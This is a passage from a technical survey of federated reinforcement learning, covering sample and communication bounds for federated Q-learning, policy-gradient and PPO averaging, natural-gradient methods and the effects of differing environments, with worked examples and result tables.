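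However, the constants are large. They grow like |S|²/(μ⁵(1−γ)⁹), where |S| is the number of states and μ is the smallest share of time any agent spends on any state–action pair. Woo and colleagues calculate that the guarantee is better than the best single-agent guarantee only if N is at least about |S|⁶|A|⁴/(1−γ)⁵, where |A| is the number of actions. With ten states, two actions and γ = 0.9, that is 1.6 trillion agents. This calculation compares two upper bounds, so it shows how loose the proof is but doesn't measure the algorithm's performance.

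Their own theorem for FedSynQ is much tighter. Leaving out logarithms and constants, each agent needs

$$\frac{|S||A|}{N\,(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples for every entry to be within ε of Q*. The factor |S||A| is the number of entries to learn. Halving ε takes four times the data, as it does for most averages of random samples. The quantity 1/(1−γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly how many steps ahead the rewards still matter. It is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99.

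The theorem holds if the number of local steps satisfies

$$H \le 1 + \frac{1}{\eta}\min\left\{\frac{1-\gamma}{8\gamma},\,\frac1N\right\}.$$

H local updates replace a fraction of about ηH of an entry's old value with the agent's own experience. With 100 agents and γ = 0.9, the condition keeps that fraction to about 1%, so only a little local noise can reach the maximum. A larger federation uses a larger η, so it must average more often. For large N and small ε, training takes about N/(1−γ) rounds in total.

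According to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, the corresponding exact rate for one agent has (1−γ)⁴ instead of (1−γ)⁵. FedSynQ's guarantee therefore improves on the single-agent rate only if N exceeds about 1/(1−γ), which is 100 agents for γ = 0.99.

### Agents that visit different states

Outside a simulator, an agent updates only the table entry for the state-action pair it has just visited. If one warehouse robot stays near the loading dock and another stays among the shelves, neither can learn the whole table alone. The earlier theorem doesn't help here, because μ is zero if even one robot never visits some pair.

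Woo and colleagues prove that it is enough for the agents to cover every pair together. If the server averages the tables equally, each agent needs about

$$\frac{C_{\text{het}}}{N\,\mu_{\text{avg}}\,(1-\gamma)^5\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, plus a start-up cost that does not depend on ε. Here μ_avg is the average share of time that the agents spend on the pair that they collectively visit least, so Nμ_avg is their combined rate of visits to it. The factor C_het measures how unevenly they divide the visits. It is 1 if all the agents behave alike, and it can reach N if only one of them ever visits some pair, which cancels the speedup. Equal averaging is wasteful there because the one agent with new information about an entry counts no more than the others, which return the old value.

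Their remedy is to choose a separate coefficient for every entry:

$$p_i(s,a) = \frac{(1-\eta)^{-n_i(s,a)}}{\sum_j (1-\eta)^{-n_j(s,a)}},$$

where $n_i(s,a)$ is the number of times agent i updated the entry during the round. Suppose η = 0.1 and one robot updated an entry ten times while the other never did. The coefficients are then 74% and 26%. This removes C_het from the bound, so the guarantee matches that of a central learner with everyone's experience, apart from logarithms and the start-up cost. The agents must upload their visit counts, which doubles the message and tells the server where each robot has been.

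### How few rounds are enough?

Salgia and Chi (2024), in *The Sample-Communication Complexity Trade-off in Federated Q-Learning*, prove a lower limit. It applies to algorithms in which agents run Q-learning locally and average their tables from time to time, with a constant learning rate or one that shrinks in a standard way. If such an algorithm takes n samples per entry at each agent and uses fewer than about

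$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\log^2 n}$$

rounds, there is an environment in which its error stays above C/(√n log³ n), where C depends only on γ. The number of agents does not appear in that expression, so a thousand agents can do no better than it allows for two. The reason is the bias from the maximum, which depends on each agent's own noise and comes to dominate the error when averaging is rare.

The theorem shows how the required number of rounds grows with the horizon but doesn't give a usable figure. For γ = 0.99 and a million samples per entry, log² n is about 191, more than the horizon of 100, and the formula has an unspecified constant. The limit is for the worst environment, so one in which the best action is always clearly better than the others may need fewer rounds.

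Salgia and Chi also give an algorithm, Fed-DVR-Q, that reaches the limit up to logarithms. It works in stages, each of which halves the error:

1. The agents fix a reference table. Each computes new targets for it from a large number of samples, and the server averages these targets.
2. Each agent computes targets from a small batch of samples twice, once with the current table and once with the reference table. The difference between the two has little noise, because both use the same samples and the tables are similar.
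3. The agent adds this difference to the averaged targets from step 1 and makes one update. The server averages the result, and the agents return to step 2 with the new table.

Each round thus contains one precise update instead of many noisy ones. With a single step per round, averaging weights gives the same result as averaging gradients, so the best-performing method in this theory is close to FedSGD with large batches.

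Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication*, arrive at a similar design while trying to withstand faulty agents. During a round, each agent leaves the table unchanged and counts how often each action led to each next state. If moving forward from some state led to the fork 700 times out of 1,000 and to a wall 300 times, the agent weights the broadcast values of those two states by 0.7 and 0.3. It then sends one target per table entry. The target for moving forward equals the average of 1,000 ordinary Q-learning targets, all computed from the shared table.

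The table below compares the guarantees, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The last two columns use γ = 0.99, N = 1,000 and ε = 1, for a value table whose entries can be as large as 100.

| Method | Samples per entry at each agent | Rounds | Samples in the example | Rounds in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, Q-learning | $1/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ | none | 100 million | none |
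| One agent, variance-reduced Q-learning | $1/((1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | none | 1 million | none |
| FedSynQ | $1/(N(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2)$ | $N/(1-\gamma)$ | 10 million | 100,000 |
| Maity and Mitra, no faulty agents | $1/(N(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2)$ | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | 10 million | 100 |
| Fed-DVR-Q | $1/(N(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2)$ | $1/(1-\gamma)$ | 1,000 | 100 |

In this example, the guarantee for 1,000 FedSynQ agents is weaker than the guarantee for one agent using Fed-DVR-Q's variance-reduction technique. However, this comparison omits large constants, such as a factor of 39,200 in one of the sample sizes prescribed for Fed-DVR-Q.

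The experiments are very small. On a problem with three states, two actions and five agents, Fed-DVR-Q reached a lower error than FedSynQ with the same ten million samples per agent and sent far fewer bits. As the number of agents N rose from 5 to 25, the samples each agent needed fell in proportion to 1/N, while communication stayed the same. Communication grew in proportion to the horizon as γ rose from 0.7 to 0.9. Maity and Mitra's simulation used γ = 0.5, a horizon of two steps, so it is weak evidence about long-term planning.

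### Taking the maximum from the shared table

Local steps are not harmful in themselves. Jiao, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning*, keep them but take the maximum from the last table that the server averaged. Apart from a rescaling of the rewards, the local update is

$$Q_i \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q_i + \eta\,\big(r + \gamma V(s_i')\big),$$

where V(s′) is the highest entry for s′ in the shared table and stays fixed until the next round. An agent's own noise no longer passes through a maximum. The targets also don't depend on the local tables, and all agents shrink their old entries by the same factor. The average table after H steps is therefore exactly the one they would have reached by averaging their temporal-difference errors at every step. Weight averaging and gradient averaging coincide here for any H.

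Jiao and colleagues study robots that should earn as much as possible per step over an unlimited time, with no discounting. Their algorithm still uses a discount factor but moves it towards 1 as training proceeds. To estimate the best average reward within ε, each agent needs about

$$\frac{|S||A|\,\lVert h^*\rVert_{\text{sp}}^3}{N\varepsilon^3}$$

samples and the federation needs about $\lVert h^*\rVert_{\text{sp}}/\varepsilon$ rounds, regardless of N. The *span* $\lVert h^*\rVert_{\text{sp}}$ is the difference in total reward between the best and the worst starting state under the best policy. If a bad start costs a robot 5 units of reward in total and ε is 0.01, the formula gives 500 rounds.

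In one version of the algorithm, the discount factor in round k is k/(k+1), so the number of rounds roughly equals the effective horizon at the end of training, as in Salgia and Chi's limit. The theorem assumes that the robot can get from any state to any other, apart from states that every policy eventually leaves for good. The sample guarantee grows with the third power of $\lVert h^*\rVert_{\text{sp}}/\varepsilon$ for estimating the best average reward, and with the fifth power for finding a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best.

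### From tables to networks

With linear function approximation, averaging weights still averages forecasts, since averaging the θs gives the same φᵀθ as averaging the agents' outputs. The speedup still holds for policy evaluation, as the one-shot results show. Q-learning is harder because it combines function approximation with off-policy data and with targets built from its own forecasts. This combination, called the *deadly triad*, can make learning diverge even with one agent. Khodadadian and colleagues therefore restricted their off-policy theorems to the tabular case.

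Liang, Zhang and Xue (2026), in *Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, avoid the problem by not averaging weights. Their agents learn fixed-length tasks, and θ comes from a least-squares fit. Each agent uploads two sums over its own data, a d-by-d matrix $\sum\varphi\varphi^\top$ and a vector $\sum\varphi\,y$, where d is the number of features and y is the target. The server adds up the agents' matrices and vectors and solves for θ, which gives the same weights as a fit to the pooled data. Averaging separately fitted weights would generally give a different answer.

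The server first fits the value function for the last step of the task and broadcasts it, so that the agents can compute up-to-date targets for the step before, and so on back to the start. Liang, Zhang and Xue prove that the total reward N agents lose while learning, compared with the best policy, grows like √(N d³L⁴T) over T attempts each. The loss per attempt is therefore proportional to 1/√(NT), as it would be for one agent making NT attempts. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of T. The proof assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are exactly or almost linear in features known in advance.

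None of these theorems covers deep Q-networks. A network with the average of two networks' weights generally does not output the average of their Q-values, so averaging before taking the maximum need not cancel the noise as it does in a table. The target network could serve as the fixed shared table if every agent copied the global model into it at the start of a round and left it unchanged. The maxima would then come from a shared network instead of a local one. If the target network follows the local network during the round, local noise gets back into the targets.

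## How are policies averaged?

A policy gradient contains no maximum, so the bias that limits local steps in Q-learning doesn't arise when agents learn policies directly. Local steps cause a different problem, because the gradient is an average over the trajectories of one particular policy, and an agent no longer follows that policy after a single local step.

### Gradients from trajectories

A *trajectory* τ is the record of one trip, with its states, actions and rewards. In agent i's environment, its probability under the policy is

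$$\mathbb{P}_i(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,P_i(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where ρ gives the chance of each starting state and $P_i$ the chance of each next state. The expected return $J_i$ sums $\mathbb{P}_i(\tau)R(\tau)$ over all trajectories. Since $\nabla\mathbb{P}_i = \mathbb{P}_i\nabla\log\mathbb{P}_i$, its gradient is

$$\nabla J_i(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

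The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms for the starting state and the transitions drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on θ. A robot can therefore estimate the gradient from its own trips without knowing the transition probabilities in its home.

The agents want to maximise their average return, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. In each round of gradient averaging, the server broadcasts θ, every agent collects B trajectories with that policy, and the server sets

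$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i g_i, \qquad g_i = \frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_t\gamma^t r_t^{(b)}\sum_{l\le t}\nabla\log\pi_\theta\big(a_l^{(b)}\mid s_l^{(b)}\big).$$

The sign is plus because the agents maximise a return instead of minimising a loss. *On Global Convergence Rates for Federated Softmax Policy Gradient under Heterogeneous Environments* (Labbi, Mangold and colleagues, 2025) uses this estimator, which credits each reward only to the actions up to that moment, since later actions cannot have caused it. Agents have to cut off each trajectory at some length, which introduces a small bias. With γ = 0.95, a reward 100 steps ahead is discounted to only 0.6% of its original value.

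If the environments are identical, N agents that each collect B trajectories provide the same information as one agent that collects NB trajectories, because all of them follow the same policy. The variance of the gradient estimate falls in proportion to 1/N. FedPG-BR is a variant of this scheme that also protects against faulty agents.

### Old trajectories, new policy

In the earlier example of a robot at a fork, turning left leads to an average return of 1.8 and going forward to 1.2. A *softmax* policy gives each action a score, called a logit, and makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its logit. With two actions, the probabilities depend only on z, the left logit minus the forward logit, and the robot turns left with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

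The true gradient with respect to z is 0.6·p(1 − p). It is 0.15 at p = 0.5 and 0.096 at p = 0.8, and it approaches zero as the robot becomes certain. Now suppose an agent collects one batch at p = 0.5 and keeps computing gradients from it while p changes. Half the recorded actions are left turns with an advantage of 0.3, and half are forward moves with an advantage of −0.3. The estimate is

$$0.5\cdot 0.3\,(1-p) + 0.5\cdot(-0.3)(-p) = 0.15,$$

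whatever p is. The agent goes on pushing z at full speed long after the true gradient has faded. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that repeated steps of this kind often lead to destructively large policy updates.

One remedy is to collect fresh trajectories for every local step. In the method of Labbi and colleagues, each agent gathers B new trajectories with its current local policy before each step, and the server averages the weights after H steps. The estimates stay valid, but ten local steps require ten batches of trajectories. For identical environments, they prove that the number of rounds grows in proportion to 1/ε and the number of trajectories per agent in proportion to 1/(Nε³), where ε is the acceptable shortfall in return and N, the number of agents, is not too large. Halving ε therefore doubles the rounds but requires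 eight times as many trajectories. The theorem assumes that the probability of the best action does not approach zero during training.

The other remedy is to reuse old trajectories and weight each action by an *importance ratio*,

$$q_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

At p = 0.8 the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for left turns and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for forward moves. Multiplying the two parts of the estimate by these ratios gives 0.048 + 0.048 = 0.096, the correct gradient.

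*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that the ratio corrects for how often the policy chooses each action in a given state, but not for how often it visits each state. For example, a robot that turns left more often spends more time in rooms that its old trajectories hardly cover. A full correction would also multiply by the ratios of all earlier actions in the trajectory. But a ratio of 1.2 at each of 100 steps multiplies to about 83 million, so a few trajectories would determine almost the whole estimate.

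### How PPO limits the damage

PPO uses the ratio of each single action and removes the incentive to move it far from 1. Its objective is the average over time steps of

$$\min\Big(q_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(q_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\Big),$$

where $A_t$ is the estimated advantage and "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range by the nearest end of it. A common setting is ε = 0.2. Every ratio is 1 at the start of an update, so the initial direction is that of the ordinary policy gradient.

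At the fork, left turns have a positive advantage, and the objective stops increasing with their probability once their ratio exceeds 1.2, at p = 0.6. Forward moves have a negative advantage, and the objective stops increasing as their probability falls once their ratio drops below 0.8, also at p = 0.6. Beyond that point the old batch gives no gradient, so more local steps don't change this choice. If the policy had moved the wrong way, the minimum would select the unclipped term, whose gradient moves the policy back.

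Schulman and colleagues tested clipping the ratios on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Ratios without clipping scored −0.39, mainly because of a very poor result on half cheetah, a task with a running robot. Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82. The best alternative, which penalized changes to the policy and adjusted the strength of the penalty during training, scored 0.74.

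Clipping also slows drift between federated agents. If two agents start at p = 0.5 and clipping keeps both copies between 0.4 and 0.6, the average of their logit gaps corresponds to a probability in the same range. This guarantee is weaker for a neural network, because clipping only limits the incentive to move the ratio further, and gradients from other states can still push it past the limit by changing the shared weights. The limit also resets with each batch, when the agent's current policy becomes the new reference. In the example, p can reach 0.6 after the first batch and 0.72 after the second, so agents that collect many batches per round can still drift far apart. GRPO, a method for training language models, uses the same clipped ratio.

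### Shrinking the later steps

Clipping limits how far a batch can move the policy, whereas *The Gradient Convergence Bound of Federated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Efficient Communication* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2021) reduces the influence of the later local updates in a round. Each agent, a simulated car, collects a new batch of 256 time steps for every local update and stores the gradient. At the end of the round, it uploads its accumulated gradients, and the server averages them.

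This is still weight averaging even though the cars upload gradients, because with plain gradient steps, each car's gradients add up to a multiple of its change in weights.

The decay makes the method a hybrid of weight averaging and gradient averaging. Xu and colleagues multiply the gradient of local step h, counting from 0, by $\lambda^{h/2}$, both in the car's own update and in the average. This is the same as using a learning rate that shrinks during each round and resets at the start of the next. With λ = 1 the method is FedAvg. As λ approaches 0, it approaches gradient averaging, because only the first gradient counts. With λ = 0.92, the fifteenth step has 56% of the weight of the first, and fifteen steps together have the weight of 11.4 steps without decay.

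The decay reduces client drift but doesn't remove it. In the example with two agents whose joint optimum is 3, training with ten local steps at η = 0.1 settles at 2.39 without decay and at 2.47 with λ = 0.92.

The main experiment used 14 cars on a one-way, figure-eight lane with a crossing in the middle. Seven of them learned, and their reward was the average speed of all 14. The cars affect one another, but they can average their networks because they have the same controls and sensors. The table gives the size of the gradient, averaged over training. A smaller gradient means the policy is closer to a point where training would stop.

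| Local steps per round | Variant | Uploads to the server | Messages between cars | Size of gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gradient averaging | 21,000 | 0 | 1.56 |
| 10 | No decay | 2,100 | 0 | 6.34 |
| 15 | No decay | 1,400 | 0 | 9.61 |
| 1 to 15, depending on the car | No decay | 1,400 | 0 | 7.65 |
| 1 to 15, depending on the car | λ = 0.95 | 1,400 | 0 | 7.25 |
| 1 to 15, depending on the car | λ = 0.92 | 1,400 | 0 | 3.51 |
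| 10 | Neighbours exchange gradients | 2,100 | 96,000 | 1.56 |

Reducing λ from 1 to 0.95 made little difference, but reducing it further to 0.92 halved the gradient, a surprisingly large drop for a small change in the decay. The measure is also indirect, because Xu and colleagues computed every gradient on one fixed set of samples from the run with a single local step, so for all the other runs the samples came from a different policy. However, the results for the cars' average speed were consistent with the gradient results. More local steps made the speed worse, and a stronger decay made learning faster.

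In the last row, connected cars partly average their gradients before every local step. This matched gradient averaging with a tenth of the uploads, but required 96,000 messages between cars. Counting communication alone, it saves resources only if a message between cars uses less than about a fifth of the resources of an upload to the server.

### Averaging weights is not averaging behaviour

Even if the copies stay close, it isn't obvious how their average will behave. In a tabular softmax policy the weights are the logits, so if two robots disagree about the fork, the server averages their logits.

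| | Logit gap | Probability of turning left |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 | 4 | 0.982 |
| Robot 2 | −1 | 0.269 |
| Average of the logits | 1.5 | 0.818 |
| Average of the probabilities | | 0.625 |

Averaging the two robots' logits is the same as multiplying their probabilities for each action, taking the square root, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. This gives a confident robot more influence than averaging probabilities does. If robot 1's logit gap grows from 4 to 10, its behaviour hardly changes, since it already turned left 98% of the time. But the merged policy's probability of turning left rises from 0.818 to 0.989, while the average of the probabilities only rises from 0.625 to 0.634.

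A policy that almost always picks the same action also learns slowly. At a gap of 10, the gradient at the fork is about 5,500 times smaller than at p = 0.5. In one version of their method, Labbi and colleagues therefore have the server raise any action probability in the merged policy that has become too small, taking the added probability from the most probable action.

Robots with continuous controls have a similar problem. Their policy network usually outputs the centre of a bell curve, and the robot draws its action from that curve. If one robot has learned to pass a pillar on the left and another to pass it on the right, averaging the two centres can steer a robot into the pillar.

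Averaging the probabilities can also fail, since two good policies can have a bad average. Suppose a task gives a reward of 1 if the robot makes the same choice at two forks in a row. One robot always turns left and the other always goes forward, so both get the reward every time. If their logit gaps are equal and opposite, averaging either the logits or the probabilities gives a policy that picks each direction half the time, for an average reward of 0.5. To keep both behaviours, the server would have to send out both networks and let each robot pick one for each trip.

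Over a short round, a deep network's outputs change almost linearly with its weights, so averaging the copies' weights approximately averages the changes in their logits.

### Natural gradients with small messages

The mismatch between weights and behaviour also affects single gradient steps. Moving the logit gap from 0 to 1 raises the probability of turning left from 0.5 to 0.73, while moving it from 9 to 10 changes almost nothing. A natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much the behaviour changes. The measure is the *KL divergence*, the average logarithm of the ratio between the old and the new probabilities. For small steps Δ it is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is a matrix with d rows and d columns for a policy with d weights. The largest gain within a KL limit of δ comes from the step

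$$\Delta = \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top F^{-1}g}}\;F^{-1}g.$$

At the fork, F is p(1 − p) and g is 0.6·p(1 − p), so the natural gradient F⁻¹g is 0.6 for every p and does not shrink as the robot becomes confident.

With N agents, the correct direction is $(\sum_i F_i)^{-1}\sum_i g_i$, where $F_i$ is agent i's Fisher matrix and $g_i$ is its gradient. The server cannot get this by averaging the agents' own directions, $F_i^{-1}g_i$. For example, if two agents have $F_1 = 1$, $F_2 = 3$ and gradients of 2 each, the correct direction is 4/4 = 1, but their own directions are 2 and 0.67, which average to 1.33. In standard federated natural policy gradient (FedNPG), every agent therefore uploads its Fisher matrix, which has d² entries for a policy with d parameters.

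Lan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Communication Efficiency in Federated Natural Policy Gradient via ADMM-based Gradient Updates*, avoid this with the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM), a way of splitting one optimisation problem among several machines. Each agent keeps its own estimate $y_i$ of the direction and a correction $u_i$. A round of FedNPG-ADMM runs as follows:

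1. The server broadcasts θ and the current common direction y.
2. Agent i updates its correction, $u_i \leftarrow u_i + \mu(y_i - y)$, and collects trajectories with the broadcast policy.
3. It computes its gradient $g_i$ and a new estimate, $y_i \leftarrow (F_i + \mu I)^{-1}(g_i - u_i + \mu y)$, where I is the identity matrix.
4. It uploads $y_i$ and $g_i$, which makes 2d numbers.
5. The server averages the estimates to get y and moves θ along it, using the gradients to set the length of the step.

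The constant μ pulls each estimate towards the common one, like the proximal term in FedProx, and the corrections remove the bias this causes. In the example with μ = 1, the common direction goes from 0 to 0.75, 1.00, 1.06, 1.06 and 1.05 before settling at 1. Without the corrections, it would settle at 1.2. An agent never has to write out its matrix $F_i$, because conjugate gradients, a standard method for solving such equations, only needs the product of it with a vector.

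The gradients and matrices change every round during training, and FedNPG-ADMM takes only one step towards the target before they change again. Lan and colleagues prove that it still reaches a point where the average squared gradient is below ε in a number of rounds proportional to 1/((1−γ)²ε), as standard FedNPG does. This point may not be the best policy. The proof also assumes that every change in the weights changes the behaviour. A softmax table violates this assumption, since adding the same number to all logits of a state leaves the policy unchanged.

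They tested both methods on simulated robots. The table shows final rewards, averaged over ten runs.

| Agents | Swimmer, full matrices | Swimmer, ADMM | Hopper, full matrices | Hopper, ADMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111.9 | 109.4 | 1,644 | 1,473 |
| 2 | 119.5 | 123.6 | 2,468 | 2,384 |
| 4 | 122.1 | 127.2 | 2,458 | 2,507 |
| 8 | 124.8 | 128.5 | 2,736 | 2,719 |

On the hopper, the standard deviations range from 158 to 426, which is too large to distinguish the two methods, but the gain from one agent to eight is clear. With eight agents, both methods learned faster than federated PPO and reached higher rewards on the swimmer and on a humanoid robot. On the humanoid, FedNPG-ADMM ended slightly below the version with full matrices. When only half or three quarters of the agents took part in each round, the swimmer's final reward fell by less than 6%.

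The humanoid's policy has about 727,000 weights, so sending one matrix would take roughly 4 TB at 8 bytes per number, while the two vectors take 12 MB. The vectors are still twice the size of an ordinary gradient, and the agents communicate after every policy update. Unlike FedAvg, which sends fewer messages, FedNPG-ADMM makes each message smaller. The experiments used at most eight agents, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that a larger number would have been more persuasive.

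### Actors that listen to different critics

PPO agents estimate advantages with a critic, so the server can average a second network as well as the actor. Tun and colleagues averaged only the actors. Pang and colleagues averaged both networks, so that the critic each robot receives matches the merged actor. On three tasks with differing robots, PPO agents that trained alone reached average scores of 1,923, 2,168 and 2,304. Averaging both networks raised them to 2,239, 3,370 and 2,931. The smallest gain, on the first task, is well within the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 1,100 on that task.

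Averaging the critic once per round doesn't stop the critics from diverging during the round. PPO agents usually update the critic first and then use it to update the actor. Suppose that at the fork, turning left is worth 1.8 and going forward 1.2 in the first robot's home, while in the second robot's home left is worth 1.3 and forward 1.5. After training on local data, the critics disagree about which action is better, so the first robot's actor learns to turn left and the second's learns to go forward. The server then averages these opposite changes.

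*The Actor-Critic Update Order Matters for PPO in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Xie and Song, 2025) proposes FedRAC, which swaps the order of the two updates. Each agent first updates its actor with the critic that the server sent, then trains the critic on its own data. The server averages both networks as before. If the shared critic holds the average values at the fork, 1.55 for left and 1.35 for forward, both actors move towards turning left, which is the better choice across the two homes.

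The order of actor and critic updates hardly matters on a single machine, because they alternate either way. In federated training, averaging happens between the two updates, so their order determines whether an actor learns from a local critic or a shared one. The shared critic is one round out of date, because the agents trained it on trips from the previous policy. FedNAC, an earlier method, avoids relying on either a local critic or an outdated one by averaging the critics and then the actors in separate exchanges, which requires more communication.

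In Xie and Song's analysis, the error bound for the usual order contains a term for the disagreement between the local critics, and longer training doesn't remove it. The bound for FedRAC has no such term, but it requires more accurate critics. The agents' updates can still differ under FedRAC, because the agents visit different states and because each agent's advantages also depend on its own rewards.

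The FedRAC experiments combined both orders with FedAvg, FedProx and SCAFFOLD, and averaged five runs per setting. One setting had 60 one-legged robots with legs of different sizes. Another had 20 driving environments built from street maps of ten areas of Hong Kong, each with one learning car among 20 cars that followed a fixed driving model. Only 6 of the 60 robots or 3 of the 20 learning cars took part in each round. The reversed order gave higher rewards in these settings and also with simulated two-legged runners. On the one-legged robots and the Hong Kong streets, FedRAC performed about the same with all three base methods, so correcting the drift in other ways added little once the actors shared a critic.

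The reversed order's advantage depended on the critic's quality, as the theory suggests. On the one-legged robots, the reversed order helped with a four-layer critic, whether the actor had two layers or four, but not with a two-layer critic. In a third task, cars had to climb a hill while a constant shift distorted their controls. Xie and Song expected FedRAC's lead to grow when they made the shifts more varied across cars, but it did not. They suspect that the achievable rewards change along with the shifts, which would make the gaps incomparable. SCAFFOLD with the usual order did as well as the reversed version under the most varied shifts, and it remained competitive when the number of cars rose to 600.

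Agents can also share only part of the critic. In *Collaborative Yet Personalized Policy Training*, agent i estimates the value of state s as $\varphi(s)^\top B\,\omega_i$. The agents average the matrix B, which maps the features φ(s) to a smaller set of useful ones, and each keeps its own $\omega_i$. Their advantages then differ between agents, so this arrangement suits agents that also keep part of their actor local.

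## What happens when environments differ?

When agents in different environments share one policy, they have to compromise. More experience doesn't remove the resulting loss in performance, and some averaging methods also fail to find the best shared policy. If the environments differ only slightly, agents still learn faster together at first, but an agent with enough experience of its own does better by training alone.

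### An average environment

Jin, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Environment Heterogeneity*, study agents with the same states, actions and rewards but different transition probabilities $P_i$, such as drones flying in different winds. They look for one policy with the highest average return over the $N$ environments.

Their method for value functions, QAvg, has each agent update its own table H times with

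$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q_i(s,a) + \eta\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P_i(s'\mid s,a)\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')\Big],$$

after which the server averages the tables. The update uses exact transition probabilities, so the analysis has no sampling noise and isolates the effect of the differences.

With H = 1, all agents take the maximum over the same table, so the server's average is a Q-learning update with the average transition probabilities, $\bar P = \frac1N\sum_i P_i$. Jin and colleagues call the environment with these probabilities the *imaginary environment*. If a robot gets through a doorway in 90% of its attempts in one home and 50% in another, it succeeds in 70% of attempts in the imaginary environment.

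QAvg with several local steps also converges to the best table for the imaginary environment, because the learning rate shrinks during training. After t local steps, the largest error is at most

$$\frac{16\,\gamma H}{(1-\gamma)^3(t+H)}.$$

This bound depends almost entirely on the number of rounds, t/H. Local steps are therefore safe, but the theorem doesn't show that they save communication.

A real robot stays in one home, but a robot in the imaginary environment in effect moves to a random home before every step. Suppose that in home A the hall leads only to the kitchen and the charger is in the study, while in home B the hall leads only to the study and the charger is in the kitchen. No real robot that starts in the hall can reach a charger, but half of the robots in the imaginary environment do.

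For rewards between 0 and 1, Jin and colleagues bound the difference between a policy's average value in the real environments, $\bar V$, and its value in the imaginary one, $V_I$:

$$|\bar V(s) - V_I(s)| \le \frac{\gamma\,\kappa_1}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \kappa_1 = \max_{s,\pi}\sum_{s'}\sum_i\big|P_i^\pi(s'\mid s) - \bar P^\pi(s'\mid s)\big|,$$

where $P_i^\pi$ gives the chance of each next state under policy π. It follows that the best policy for the imaginary environment falls short of the best shared policy by at most twice this bound. They also state that the imaginary value never exceeds the real average, which the charger example contradicts, but the proof of the bound doesn't use that claim.

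The bound is only useful for very similar environments. If 5% of the probability goes to a different next state in one of two homes, κ₁ is 0.1. The bound is then 9 with γ = 0.9, where no return can exceed 10, and 990 with γ = 0.99, where no return can exceed 100. Since κ₁ is a sum over agents, it also tends to grow as more agents join.

### Policies that must be random

Labbi and colleagues give an example in which averaging Q-tables fails. From the starting state, turning left leads to a goal in home 1 and leaves the robot where it is in home 2. Turning right does the reverse. The goal gives a reward of 10 at every step forever, and γ is 0.9.

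| Policy | Return in home 1 | Return in home 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 90 | 0 | 45 |
| Left nine times in ten | 89.0 | 47.4 | 68.2 |
| Left or right with equal probability | 81.8 | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| Left first, then right if still there | 90 | 81 | 85.5 |
| A separate policy for each home | 90 | 90 | 90 |

The formula in their proof gives about 74 for the equal mix instead of 81.8, apparently because of a slip in one term, but their conclusion stands. In a single environment, at least one of the best policies has no randomness. Here every policy without randomness scores 45, whatever averaging rule the server uses. A robot with a memory does better still, because it can tell from a failed left turn which home it is in. Labbi and colleagues prove with another example that a policy with memory can beat every policy that uses only the current state.

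In the imaginary environment, either turn reaches the goal half the time, so QAvg assigns both actions a value of 81.8. Its policy then picks one of them and earns 45. In tests on environments of this kind, Labbi and colleagues found that their federated policy gradient methods learned better policies than federated Q-learning.

The same example shows why averaging Q-functions trained without communication is different. In each robot's Q-table, the correct turn for its home has a value of 90 and the wrong one 81, since the robot can fix the mistake at the next step. The average is 85.5 for both actions, which assumes that the robot will know which home it is in from the next step on.

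If a third action leads to a room worth 83 in both homes, QAvg chooses that room, because 83 is better than either turn in the imaginary environment. In the average of the separately trained tables, a turn has a higher value, 85.5, and the resulting policy earns 45.

Jin and colleagues note that tables averaged without communication do not match QAvg in theory or performance. Their test used five small grids in which a robot had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while wind of varying strength pushed it. They also tested two versions of PAvg, their method for averaging policies, one that averages tables of action probabilities and one that uses softmax policies. The table gives the average return.

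| Local steps per round | Q-tables | Softmax policies | Probability tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 129.6 | 126.9 | 122.1 |
| 4 | 129.6 | 129.7 | 124.9 |
| 8 | 129.6 | 129.6 | 126.0 |
| 16 | 129.6 | 129.5 | 125.6 |
| No communication | 129.1 | 127.0 | 90.9 |

The lack of communication barely affected the Q-tables in this test, but it severely reduced the return of the averaged probability tables. For policies, a moderate number of local steps worked best, as their theory predicts. That theory measures heterogeneity by

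$$\kappa_2 = \max_\pi \frac1N\sum_i\big\lVert\nabla J_i(\pi) - \nabla J(\pi)\big\rVert,$$

the average distance between an agent's gradient and the gradient of the shared objective J. After T steps, the best policy found by PAvg falls short of the best shared policy by at most a constant times κ₂ + 1/√T, so longer training removes only part of the possible shortfall.

### Why the starting state matters

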